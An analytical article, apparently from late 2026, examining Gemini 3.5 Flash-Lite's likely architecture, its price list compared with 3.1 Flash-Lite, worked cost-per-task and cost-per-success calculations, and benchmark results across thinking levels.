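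"Based on" could mean that Flash-Lite shares Pro's design, learned from Pro through distillation, or both. The phrase seems to be standard wording, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* also uses it. But Google refers readers to the Pro card specifically for the architecture, so Flash-Lite is very probably a mixture-of-experts model too. Google has also used this design in a smaller tier before, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that the 2.5 models use it.

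The evidence for distillation is also strong, though older. Google's Gemini Team reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that it used distillation for the models of "Flash size and below" in that series. The team saved storage by keeping only a limited number of the larger model's probabilities for each token. Elsworth and colleagues say that Flash-Lite was made by distillation, and describe both it and Flash as smaller models. They wrote almost a year before 3.5 Flash-Lite was released, but Google would have had little reason to abandon the technique.

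| Technique | Documented for Gemini | In 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Gemini 3 Pro and the 2.5 series | Very probable, from the chain of cards |
| Distillation | Flash and Flash-Lite models in 2025 | Probable |
| Lower precision | Gemini models in general | Plausible; number of bits unknown |
| Speculative decoding | Gemini services in general | Plausible |

Google says even less about the hardware that runs Flash-Lite. In the cards, it names TPUs as the chips used for training but doesn't say which chips handle customers' requests. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) covers two recent TPUs, Ironwood and TPUv8i, and reports up to 50% better performance per dollar for Google's chips in a comparison with Nvidia's. Flash-Lite may run on Ironwood, TPUv8i, older chips or a mixture.

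The published speed isn't enough to determine the model's size. A small model on one chip or a larger one spread over several could generate 350 tokens per second, and any estimate of size would also depend on the batch size, precision and use of speculative decoding.

The comparison with 3.1 Flash-Lite is slightly more informative. If the two models are the same size and run on the same hardware, they should write at about the same speed, as they did in Artificial Analysis's tests. Each token would then also cost Google about the same to produce, even though Google charges 67% more for output from 3.5 Flash-Lite.

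## The price list

Google charges more for 3.5 Flash-Lite than for 3.1 Flash-Lite on nearly every item in its price list. Audio input became cheaper, and the main fees for cache storage and Google Search stayed the same.

The table shows the prices in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* at the end of November 2026. The hourly storage fee comes from Google's separate list for developers. Prices are per million tokens unless the table gives another unit.

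| Charge | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: text, image or video input | $0.30 | $0.25 | +20% |
| Standard: audio input | $0.30 | $0.50 | −40% |
| Standard: output, including reasoning | $2.50 | $1.50 | +67% |
| Batch and Flex: text, image or video input | $0.15 | $0.125 | +20% |
| Batch and Flex: audio input | $0.15 | $0.25 | −40% |
| Batch and Flex: output | $1.25 | $0.75 | +67% |
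| Priority: text, image or video input | $0.54 | $0.45 | +20% |
| Priority: audio input | $0.54 | $0.90 | −40% |
| Priority: output | $4.50 | $2.70 | +67% |
| Cached text, image or video input (Standard) | $0.03 | $0.025 | +20% |
| Cached audio input (Standard) | $0.03 | $0.05 | −40% |
| Cache storage, per million tokens per hour (Standard) | $1.00 | $1.00 | None |
| Google Search, per 1,000 searches after 5,000 free each month | $14 | $14 | None |

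Cached input is 90% cheaper than ordinary input in every service tier. The storage fee for 3.5 Flash-Lite is $1.00 in every tier, while the fee for 3.1 Flash-Lite falls to $0.50 under Batch and rises to $1.80 under Priority.

Unlike 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite has no surcharge for long prompts, so filling the whole context window costs about 31 cents. Google Cloud adds 10% if a customer needs processing to stay in one region, such as the European Union, which raises the standard price to $0.33 for input and $2.75 for output. Failed requests are free. Agents that operate a screen may be billed for more input than on the older model, because Google began counting the descriptions of an agent's tools as input tokens with Gemini 3.5.

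### Batch, Flex and Priority

Developers can pay less by accepting delay, or more to avoid it. Standard is the default, and Google describes its response time as "seconds to minutes".

Batch costs half as much. The customer submits a file of requests and collects the answers when they are ready, which can take up to 24 hours. This suits work that isn't urgent, such as processing a company's receipts for the month. Batch also has higher usage limits than the other options.

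Flex costs the same as Batch, but the customer's program sends a request and waits for the reply, as with an ordinary request. Google's *Flex inference* gives a target of one to 15 minutes. The difference matters for agents, because each step depends on the one before. A ten-step job could take ten days if every step went through Batch and took the full 24 hours. With Flex, it would take between ten minutes and two and a half hours if Google met its target.

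Google can offer Flex at half price because it runs Flex requests on spare capacity and drops them when other customers need the chips. It doesn't move dropped requests to Standard, since that would double the price without the customer's permission. Developers have to write code that retries them, and Google advises developers to have their programs wait at least ten minutes for a reply.

Priority costs 80% more than Standard for both Flash-Lite models. Google handles Priority requests before all others and doesn't drop them to make room. *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* (Loher and Harrirou, 2026) suggests Priority for live customer support and for screening posts as they appear. It says only customers on the two higher levels of paid account can use it.

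Customers can use Priority only up to a limit, which by default is 30% of the standard limit, according to Google's *Priority inference*. Google treats requests above the limit as Standard and charges the Standard price for them. Each reply shows which service the customer got, so developers can check what they are paying for.

Priority probably makes little difference to a typical Flash-Lite request. Vercel's median wait for the first token is already about half a second, so the extra 80% mainly pays for protection during busy periods. Priority may also not work reliably. In *We are getting a lot of 429 Errors calling the Vertex API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one customer complained that the setting had no effect, even with Google's own example. That customer was using 2.5 Flash, and Google had posted an incident notice about the 429 errors, so the problem may not affect Flash-Lite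 today.

### Repeated prompts and web searches

Caching saves $0.27 for every million tokens that a request reuses, but storing a million tokens costs $1.00 an hour. Storage therefore pays for itself once at least four requests an hour use the same text. This holds for a prompt of any length, because the saving and the storage fee both grow in proportion to the number of tokens. A shop that sends the same instructions with hundreds of messages an hour would save almost 90% on that part of its input, while one that gets two messages an hour would lose money by caching them.

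Web searches can cost far more than tokens. Each customer gets 5,000 free searches a month, shared across their Gemini models. After that, a search costs 1.4 cents, as much as about 47,000 input tokens or 5,600 output tokens. A single question can lead to several searches, and Google charges for each one. If an agent searches three times and writes a 500-token answer, the searches cost 4.2 cents and the answer about 0.13 cents. Google doesn't charge for the input tokens that the search results add, and Batch and Flex don't reduce the search fee.

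For the 2.5 models, Google Cloud charges $35 per 1,000 prompts that use search, however many searches each prompt needs, so the newer system is more expensive for prompts that need three or more searches. The free allowance has also shrunk. Customers of 2.5 Flash-Lite got 1,500 prompts a day, or about 45,000 a month, shared with other Flash models. Google recommends 3.5 Flash-Lite for "agentic search", so search fees will matter more to some customers than the price per token.

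### The free tier

Developers can also use 3.5 Flash-Lite for free, within lower usage limits. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google may use free users' prompts and the model's responses to improve its products and machine learning technology, and human reviewers may read them. Google doesn't use paying customers' content to improve its products.

The free tier is reasonable for testing prompts on invented examples, but a poor choice for real complaints that contain customers' names and addresses. It doesn't include caching, and developers can use Google Search with it only in AI Studio, Google's website for testing models.

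### Where the new model is cheaper

For text, images and video, 3.5 Flash-Lite costs more than 3.1 Flash-Lite for the same number of tokens. The increase is close to 20% when almost all the tokens are input, as in sorting messages, and close to 67% when almost all are output. With ten input tokens for every output token, it is 37.5%.

Customers who can wait can avoid the increase by switching from Standard to Flex. The new model's Flex price is 40% below the older model's Standard price for input and 17% below it for output. The older model's Flex price is lower still.

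Audio is different because Google now charges one rate for every kind of input. An hour of recorded speech, at 32 tokens a second, costs 3.5 cents to send to the new model and 5.8 cents to send to the old one. The new model's output costs more, so it is cheaper overall only when:

0.30 × input + 2.50 × output < 0.50 × input + 1.50 × output

This simplifies to input > 5 × output, so audio work is cheaper on the new model when it uses more than five input tokens per output token. This break-even ratio is the same for Batch, Flex and Priority because Google scales all the prices together. Written instructions sent with the recording raise the ratio slightly because text input became more expensive.

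For a ten-minute phone call of 19,200 tokens, the new model is cheaper if it writes fewer than 3,840 output tokens. A 200-token summary of the call costs 0.63 cents on the new model and 0.99 cents on the old one, a saving of 37%. A full transcript would usually be cheaper too, because a call at 150 words a minute contains 1,500 words, or roughly 1,900 to 2,500 tokens. Asking for a translation as well, or for a lot of reasoning, could easily cancel the saving.

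### The rising price of Flash-Lite

The July price increase was the third in a row. The table uses Google Cloud's prices per million tokens, and the release dates of the two oldest models come from Google Cloud's *model versions*.

| Model | Release | Text input | Audio input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | February 2025 | $0.075 | $0.075 | $0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | July 2025 | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
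| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | March 2026 (preview) | $0.25 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | $0.30 | $0.30 | $2.50 |

The biggest increase came in March with 3.1 Flash-Lite, which cost 2.5 times as much as 2.5 Flash-Lite for text input and 3.75 times as much for output. Google called it the most cost-efficient model of its series, a comparison that excluded the cheaper 2.5 models. 3.5 Flash-Lite came out one day short of a year after 2.5 Flash-Lite, at three times the price for text input and 6.25 times the price for output. Only the audio input price has returned to the 2.5 Flash-Lite level.

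Before these increases, a developer in another forum thread, *Extend EOL for Gemini Flash cost-effective models*, argued against withdrawing an older Flash-Lite model because it was hard to move clients to something more expensive when the old model already did the job. Another, who used Flash-Lite to recognize images, hoped for a Gemini 3 version, which Google later released at a much higher price.

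3.5 Flash-Lite has the same text prices as 2.5 Flash, the mid-sized model from June 2025 that it is meant to replace, at $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), Google has automatically sent requests for 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December 2026 and charged the newer model's rates. These customers pay the same for text as before and 70% less for audio, which cost $1.00 on 2.5 Flash.

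Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs the same as the older 2.5 Flash and has taken over much of its work. The price of the Flash tier rose too, to $1.50 for input and $9.00 for output with 3.5 Flash. Customers who switch to 3.5 Flash-Lite from 2.5 Flash get a newer model for the same price per token, but those who switch from 2.5 Flash-Lite pay much more.

That second customer may not have to move yet. According to Google's December notice, 2.5 Flash-Lite is still available through the API. But TechDevNotes' *gemini docs*, a log of changes to Google's documentation, records that since September Google has limited the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, so the cheapest Flash-Lite for a new customer is 3.1. Existing users can't be sure how long they will have access. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer pointed out that one Google page gave no shutdown date while another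 gave 20 October 2026.

Google calls 3.5 Flash-Lite its "most cost-effective 3.5-class model", which is accurate as far as price goes. It costs a fifth as much as 3.5 Flash for input and 28% as much for output. But its text prices are also the highest Google has charged for a Flash-Lite model since at least the 2.0 series.

On its developer price list, Google calls 3.5 Flash-Lite its "most cost-efficient GA model" (GA stands for general availability). This is wrong if it refers to price, because 3.1 Flash-Lite has been generally available since May and costs less. Google may mean value for money, since its product page claims a better "price-to-performance ratio" than 3.1 Flash-Lite's. That could be true for an agent that often failed with the older model, but a shop whose complaints 3.1 Flash-Lite already sorts correctly would pay more for the same labels.

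## What a finished task costs

Google charges by the token, so the cost of a job depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used. Willison noted in a May 2026 blog post, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, that 3.5 Flash cost six times as much per token as 3.1 Flash-Lite. Yet running Artificial Analysis's whole test set cost about 17 times as much with 3.5 Flash ($1,552) as with 3.1 Flash-Lite ($93.60).

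The cost per task is the total charge for one job:

cost per task = uncached input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price

A request with 10,000 uncached input tokens, 40,000 cached input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 0.67 cents on 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.25) and 0.50 cents on 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### The July result

Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing an average cost per task in June, along with a new version of its Intelligence Index. Half of the index's weight went to agent tasks: office work, jobs in a terminal and customer service for a bank. The office tasks carried the most weight and allowed an agent up to 250 turns, each made up of one request to the model and its reply.

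In July, Artificial Analysis reported that the cost per task at the high thinking level had risen from 4 cents with 3.1 Flash-Lite to 9 cents with 3.5 Flash-Lite. It attributed the increase to Google's new prices, which had outweighed the drop in output. The published token counts make it possible to check this:

| Per task | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 20,000 | 13,000 |
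| Cost of output | 3.0 cents | 3.25 cents |
| Published total | 4 cents | 9 cents |
| Remainder, for input | 1 cent | 5.75 cents |

Output costs almost the same on both models, because the new model's shorter output nearly offsets its higher output price. Input prices rose by 20%, which would turn 1 cent of input into 1.2 cents. So the new prices and shorter output give a total of about 4.5 cents, half the published figure.

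The other 4.5 cents probably comes from the new model processing more input. If both models had the same share of their input cached, the new one processed nearly five times as much per task. Artificial Analysis rounds its costs to whole cents, so the true multiple could be from just under three to about ten.

Less caching could also explain some of the increase, since an uncached token costs ten times as much as a cached one. To explain all of it, the cached share of input would have to fall sharply, for example from 90% with the old model to about 10% with the new one. Artificial Analysis didn't divide the cost into input and output in its announcement, so the claim that the new model processes more input is an inference.

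Google's 3.5 Flash, released in May, is a close precedent, though. Artificial Analysis found that it cost 5.5 times as much to test as Gemini 3 Flash, although it wrote about the same amount, 73 million tokens against 72 million. Artificial Analysis attributed a large rise in input tokens mainly to more turns in the agent tasks. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash follows Anthropic and OpenAI* adds that the model averaged 49 turns per task in the office-work test, more than any other model tested and about twice as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

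Subtracting the cost of output from those totals leaves about $66 in input costs for Gemini 3 Flash and $895 for 3.5 Flash. Input prices had tripled, so 3.5 Flash processed roughly 4.5 times as much input, close to the estimate for Flash-Lite. Flash-Lite also improved most on agent tasks, where a model that continues working takes more turns than one that stops early.

### The November figure

In late November, Artificial Analysis listed 3.5 Flash-Lite at 69 cents per task, almost eight times the July figure. Google had not raised the price. Artificial Analysis had changed the tasks, so the two figures are not comparable. The older model's cost rose too, at constant token prices:

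| Test set | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| July | $0.04 | $0.09 |
| Late October | $0.06 | |
| November | $0.19 | $0.69 |

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes much longer tasks than it did in July. The office tasks now come from projects with thousands of source files, and an agent can take up to 500 turns on each task. Another test has 100 questions about professional documents totaling 4,592 pages, and the model receives each document's full text and page images.

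The comparison within November is more useful because the two models were tested on almost the same set, with slightly different versions of one terminal benchmark. Artificial Analysis put 3.1 Flash-Lite at 19 cents per task, so the new model cost about 3.6 times as much.

These figures also support the inference about input. The new model's estimated 29,000 output tokens per task cost roughly 7 cents, and the old model's 15,000 cost roughly 2 cents. Input therefore made up about nine-tenths of the cost per task on both models. The new model processed about three times as much input as the old one, after adjusting for its higher price and again assuming that the same share of input was cached for both.

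By November, Artificial Analysis was using live measurements of each model's typical cache hit rate to calculate costs, instead of the rate during the test. A published cost could therefore change even if the model, the tasks and the prices stayed the same.

Vals AI (2026), another company that tests models, measured 54 cents per test for 3.5 Flash-Lite at the high level on its own set of tasks. A developer can't use 9, 54 or 69 cents as an estimate for a different job, and would do better to run a sample of that job and count the tokens.

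### When shorter output makes up for the higher price

A customer moving from 3.1 Flash-Lite might hope to recover the price increase through shorter output. Suppose both models read the same uncached text, the old model reads k input tokens for each output token it writes, and the new model writes r tokens for each one the old model wrote. The costs are equal, in dollars per million old output tokens, when:

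0.30k + 2.50r = 0.25k + 1.50

r = 0.6 − 0.02k

With almost no input, the new model has to produce 40% fewer output tokens than the old one to cost the same. With ten input tokens per old output token, it has to produce 60% fewer. Beyond 30, it costs more even if it produces no output. Caching reduces the savings needed, because the two models' cached input prices differ by only half a cent per million tokens. If all the input is cached, the costs are equal when r = 0.6 − 0.002k, where r is the ratio of new to old output tokens and k is the number of input tokens per old output token.

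In July the new model wrote 0.65 times as much as the old one, which is too much to meet the condition for any value of k, whether or not the input is cached. Rounding in the token counts could lower that ratio only to about 0.61, which is still too high. In November the new model wrote 1.35 times as much over the whole test set. The condition is the same at Batch and Flex prices, but it doesn't apply to audio, whose input price fell.

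### Classifying a million short texts

Consider a company that wants to label a million customer messages at the minimal thinking level. Each request has 500 input tokens, including the instructions, and 20 output tokens. The bill at Google's list prices is:

| | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Input, 500 million tokens | $125 | $150 |
| Output, 20 million tokens | $30 | $50 |
| Total, Standard | $155 | $200 |
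| Total, Batch | $77.50 | $100 |

The new model costs 29% more. This task uses 25 input tokens for every output token, so the new model would match the old one's cost only if it cut its answer from 20 tokens to two. That might be possible if the old answer included an explanation nobody reads, but then the company could shorten the old model's answers too.

The thinking level affects cost much more than the choice of model does. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) tested 3.1 Flash-Lite on the rules for shipping dangerous goods. A thousand questions cost 4 cents at the minimal thinking level, 24 cents at low, 53 cents at medium and $1.25 at high. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the difference between minimal and high equals about 800 tokens per question. If 3.5 Flash-Lite wrote that many extra tokens per message,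 the $200 bill would become $2,200.

### An agent that rereads its work

An agent sends the model its full history at each step, including its instructions, earlier actions and tool results. The model therefore processes the same text many times, and total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and takes 20 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 1,500, so the context grows by 2,000. Over the whole task the model reads 480,000 tokens and writes 10,000. Only 43,000 of the input tokens are new. The other 437,000 are text the model has already read, and they cost a tenth as much with caching.

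| Cost of the task | 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no caching | 13.5 cents | 16.9 cents | 25% |
| Standard, with caching | 3.7 cents | 5.1 cents | 39% |
| Batch or Flex, no caching | 6.8 cents | 8.5 cents | 25% |
| Batch or Flex, with caching | 1.8 cents | 2.6 cents | 39% |

An agent would normally use Flex rather than Batch. The table leaves out cache storage, which would add at most about 0.4 cents to a task lasting five minutes.

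Caching cuts the cost by about 70% on the new model. It also widens the relative cost gap between the two models, because output becomes a larger part of the bill and its price rose the most. On 3.5 Flash-Lite with caching, output is 2% of the tokens but 49% of the cost.

Real coding agents have a similar pattern. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that, at low thinking effort and the list prices of the open model Kimi K3, cached input was about 90% of the tokens and 27% of the cost, while output was under 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

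The example also shows how a model can write less and still cost more. If 3.5 Flash-Lite took 40 steps where the old model took 20, with the context still growing by 2,000 tokens a step, it would read 1.76 million tokens. Even if it wrote 35% less in total, the task would cost 9.1 cents with caching, against 3.7 cents for the old model. These figures are very close to the published 9 and 4 cents. The numbers in the example are invented, so the match is partly luck, but doubling the steps is enough to produce an increase of that size.

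Some agents take far more steps than this. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on managing computer infrastructure, describes one attempt that read about 60 million tokens over 1,630 steps. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most expensive model in the paper's comparison, at $193.93 for a set of 12 tasks that cost about $1.00 with DeepSeek V4 Flash. It still scored below the leading Claude models. At 3.5 Flash-Lite's prices, reading 60 million tokens would cost $18 without caching and $1.80 with every token cached. Limiting the number of steps is a sensible precaution even with a cheap model.

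### Cost per success

The costs so far are per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Failed attempts can cost more than successful ones. In the coding runs in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), the median failed run used 181,806 input tokens, while the median completed run used 81,510. A model that costs more per attempt can therefore cost less per finished task if it fails less often.

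*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) gives a simple formula for this:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If attempts are independent and succeed half the time, a customer needs two attempts on average to finish a task. At 5 cents per attempt, each finished task costs 10 cents. An 8-cent attempt that succeeds 90% of the time costs less per finished task, at 8.9 cents.

In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, allowing Gemini 3.8 Flash 40 steps instead of 20 raised its success rate from about 13% to 29%. The cost per attempt rose by about 80%, but the cost per solved task fell from $4.44 to $3.50. Longer runs don't always help. With 3.5 Flash, the extra steps led to repetitive reasoning, and a solved task cost $8.69 at 40 steps.

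The formula works for one task at a time, and an average success rate can make retries look better than they are. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave models 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. The open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of its attempts but never solved about one task in ten. If every task had had a 51.7% chance of success, 20 attempts would have solved practically all of them. For the tasks it never solved, the cost per success is infinite, however many times a customer pays to retry.

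*Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026) measured the cost and accuracy of 3.5 Flash-Lite on 120 biology questions at the low thinking level. The model answered 46.7% correctly and cost $2.06 per 1,000 questions, or 0.44 cents per correct answer. Anthropic's small model Haiku 5.5 cost about 0.11 cents per correct answer. Flash-Lite declined to answer 27 of the 120 questions. A refusal is better than a wrong answer because a program can detect it and send the question elsewhere.

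Artificial Analysis's results count against Google's claim that 3.5 Flash-Lite has a better price-to-performance ratio than 3.1 Flash-Lite. In July, the new model scored 1.44 times as high as the old one and cost 2.25 times as much per task. In November, it scored twice as high and cost 3.6 times as much. The comparison is rough because an index score isn't a success rate, but in both months the increase in cost was much larger than the increase in score.

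Google's claim is more plausible if the two models use the same number of tokens. Google DeepMind reports that the new model solves 54.2% of the programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and the old one solves 38.3%. At those success rates, the 20-step agent task above would cost 9.4 cents per success on the new model and 9.6 cents on the old one, with caching. At the July averages of 9 and 4 cents per attempt, each success would cost 16.6 cents on the new model and 10.4 cents on the old one.

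The token bill leaves out the cost of dealing with failures, which somebody has to notice and put right. Adding that gives:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + failure rate × cost of a failure) / success rate

With the July costs and the SWE-Bench Pro success rates, the new model is cheaper per success once a failure costs more than about 8 cents, which someone paid $30 an hour earns in about ten seconds. If each failure costs 50 cents, a success costs 59 cents on the new model and 91 cents on the old one. These totals are only illustrative because the rates and costs come from different tests. Still, for work that people have to check and correct, reliability could easily matter more than the price of tokens.

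The same reasoning applies to the million messages, which cost $45 more to label with the new model. On token costs alone, even a perfect new model would be cheaper per correct label only if the old one got fewer than 77.5% right. But if the new model labels 1,000 more messages correctly, it pays for itself as long as each wrong label costs the company more than 4.5 cents.

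## Quality compared with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite costs more than 3.1 Flash-Lite and is much better at agent work, but only slightly better at most other things. It scores 16 to 23 points higher on percentage-scored tests of coding and computer use, and about one point higher on chart reading. The main scores come mostly from the high thinking level, and there is little evidence of improvement at the default minimal level.

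### Scores on the main tests

Google DeepMind published these scores in its model card. All are percentages except those for GDPval-AA v2, which uses a rating scale.

| Test | What the model has to do | 3.5 Flash-Lite | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Complete technical jobs by typing commands in a terminal | 54.0 | 31.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix bugs and add features in real software projects | 54.2 | 38.3 |
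| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | 74.0 | 54.3 |
| MLE-Bench | Build machine-learning models for past data-science competitions | 39.2 | 22.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce professional work such as reports and spreadsheets | 1140 | 642 |
| CharXiv Reasoning, without tools | Answer questions about charts from scientific papers | 74.5 | 73.2 |
| CharXiv Reasoning, with tools | The same | 76.5 | 75.6 |
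| GDM-MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | Find and repeat one of eight similar passages in a long conversation | 72.2 | 60.1 |
| GDM-MRCR v2, at one million tokens | The same | 21.3 | 12.3 |

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, so the new model completes about 48 of them and the old one about 28. On OSWorld-Verified, the failure rate fell from 46% to 26%. If a company's tasks were similar, it would have over 40% fewer failed attempts to correct.

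An agent's score also depends on its harness, the program that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. For Terminal-Bench, Google used the standard harness, Terminus 2. When Google tested 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro in May, it used an internal version of Antigravity, its coding tool, and averaged five runs. On OSWorld-Verified, it allowed 100 steps per task. Google probably tested Flash-Lite the same way, so developers who use a different harness may get different results.

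Outside measurements support part of the table. The GDPval-AA ratings come from Artificial Analysis, which also measured the new model at 53.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gain of 22.5 points. Both numbers almost exactly match Google's. The SWE-Bench Pro result has only indirect support from Vals AI, which measured the new model at 75.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a different set of 500 coding tasks. That score shows the model is good at coding, but not how much it has improved.

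In τ³-Banking, another of Artificial Analysis's tests, the model has to search a bank's documents and take several actions to resolve a customer's problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 16.5% of the time, nearly double Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 8.7%, but still too rarely to be reliable on these tasks.

### What the 498-point gap means

For GDPval-AA, AI judges compare two models' work on the same task without knowing which model produced which. Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts how often judges will prefer one model's work to the other's:

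expected preference rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

For a rating difference of 498, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.245)), so judges should prefer the new model's work in about 95% of comparisons. This is a prediction from the ratings, which also depend on comparisons with other models, and not a count of direct contests between the two.

Artificial Analysis set human performance at 1000 on this version of the test. By the same formula, judges should prefer the new model's work to a person's 69% of the time, and the old model's only 11% of the time. That is a large gain for a small model, but the judges are language models, which may prefer a well-presented report even if it contains a mistake.

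### Charts, long documents and medical cases

The gain on CharXiv is 1.3 points without tools and 0.9 with them. A company that uses Flash-Lite to read numbers from charts would probably pay more without noticing a difference in quality.

Long-document recall improved more, but it is still poor at the full context length. The model scored 72.2% at 128,000 tokens and 21.3% at one million, though the two scores are not directly comparable. Google explained for the March model that the 128,000-token score is cumulative, so it includes shorter prompts, while the one-million-token score covers only that length. A test using only 128,000-token prompts would probably have produced a score below 72.2%. Even so, 21.3% is too low for work that depends on finding the right passage among several similar ones. Splitting the material, or searching it first and sending only the relevant parts, is likely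 to work better than filling the context window.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Google researchers Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) also gave several Gemini models, including both Flash-Lite models, 3,200 invented patient cases and compared their plans with published clinical guidance. Without web search or guideline text, larger and newer models followed the guidance more often, from 71.6% of plans for 3.1 Flash-Lite to 83.1% for 3.8 Flash. An AI grader scored the plans, and it gave the same score as physicians 89% of the time in a check on 200 cases.

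The researchers also gave the models the correct guideline, either in full or as a short extract. Every model did better with the extract, and the difference was larger on average for the two Flash-Lite models than for the Flash models. The full guideline covers many kinds of patient, and advice meant for other patients seems to hurt smaller models' performance more. Web search also helped the Flash-Lite models very little, so adding more text to a prompt doesn't reliably make up for a model's small size.

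### Which thinking level produced the scores

Google DeepMind doesn't state a thinking level in its table for 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the scores were probably all obtained at high. The GDPval-AA rating of 1140 is the one Artificial Analysis obtained at high, and the two Terminal-Bench scores are close enough to suggest that Google used high there too. Google also used high by default in its March tests of 3.1 Flash-Lite. Vals AI used high as well.

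In its launch post, Google claims that the model "significantly outperforms 3.1 Flash-Lite" across thinking levels, but it doesn't give a score for each level. The missing scores matter because the default level is minimal. In Jacey's test, responses took more than twice as long at high as at minimal, so the highest scores and the shortest waits come from different settings.

The thinking level can have a large effect on quality. Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026), in *ArgGYM*, tested models on 1,440 problems in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. For example, someone who hears that an animal is a bird may conclude that it flies, then withdraw the conclusion on learning that it is a penguin. The models had to do this with formal rules, and an answer counted only if it was completely correct. 3.5 Flash-Lite solved:

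- 18.2% at low
- 29.3% at medium
- 35.1% at high

Raising reasoning from low to medium accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement. Even at high, the model solved only 20.6% of problems in the most complex third of the levels, compared with 54.2% in the simplest third. The researchers didn't report a result for minimal reasoning.

A small test by the company Return Signals does include the minimal setting and compares both generations. *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lost to 3.1 Flash-Lite* describes the company's subagent, which searches online shops' catalogs and recommends products. The company tested it on 13 separate catalog tasks and on complete conversations in which another model wrote the reply to the shopper. The company describes 42 conversations, but its percentages correspond to 35, so the table uses 35.

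| Thinking level | Catalog tasks passed, of 13 | | Conversations passed, of 35 | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **3.5** | **3.1** | **3.5** | **3.1** |
| Minimal | 11 | 11 | 32 | 33 |
| Medium | 13 | 13 | 31 | 34 |
| High | 13 | 12 | 32 | 31 |

Return Signals concluded that upgrading to the new model would have made its agent worse and more expensive. The evidence on cost is stronger. Each successful conversation cost 55% more with the new model at minimal and 93% more at medium. The differences in quality were one, three and one conversations out of 35, which could easily be due to chance. The company had also built its subagent around earlier Gemini models, so the subagent's instructions may suit them better. But it chose cases that had caused its agent trouble, which could put the older models at a disadvantage.

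The results at high suggest a problem with the published comparisons. The old model did best at medium here and got worse at high, where it used nearly four times as many tokens per successful catalog task. The new model was slightly ahead in both tests at high. If the old model often reasons too long at that level, comparing both models at high exaggerates the benefit of upgrading for customers who had been running the old one at medium. One small test can't establish that, but developers should compare the new model with the old one at the level they use.

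At the minimal level, the two models were practically tied. Google's claim could still be true, since 13 easy-to-pass tasks and 35 conversations could miss a real improvement. But a shop that sorts complaints at the default level has no strong reason to expect better labels from the new model, and should test it on a sample of its own messages before paying more.

### Why the Intelligence Index scores fell

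In July 2026, Artificial Analysis gave 3.5 Flash-Lite 36 points on its Intelligence Index and 3.1 Flash-Lite 25, with both models on their high setting. By late November, it listed the new model at 12 and the old one at 6. Both scores fell because Artificial Analysis had replaced most of the tests with harder ones.

Most of the 11-point gain probably comes from the three agent tests that made up half of the July index: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking. Terminal-Bench added 3.6 points (22.5 × 16%) and τ³-Banking added 1.1 (7.8 × 14%). Artificial Analysis now converts Elo ratings into index scores by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. If it did the same with GDPval-AA in July, the 498-point gain on that test added another 5.0 points.

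Agent work therefore accounts for 9.7 points of the gain, leaving about 1.3 for everything else, including science questions, factual knowledge and reasoning over long documents. Those tests made up the other half of the index, so their scores rose by less than three points on average. The exact figure is uncertain because Artificial Analysis rounds its index scores, but it is consistent with the small gain on charts.

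The company changed the index in stages. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a minor update on 6 August, with new grading models and a newer version of the banking test, which raised scores slightly. The larger change came with version 5, in use by late November. Artificial Analysis then divided the index equally between office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and dropped GDPval-AA and the banking test. The new coding and science tests include:

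- FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes real software projects and gets no credit if it fails any essential check
- Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder set of 66 terminal tasks
- Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 research tasks in a terminal
- the 40 hardest problems from a set of 70 in research-level physics

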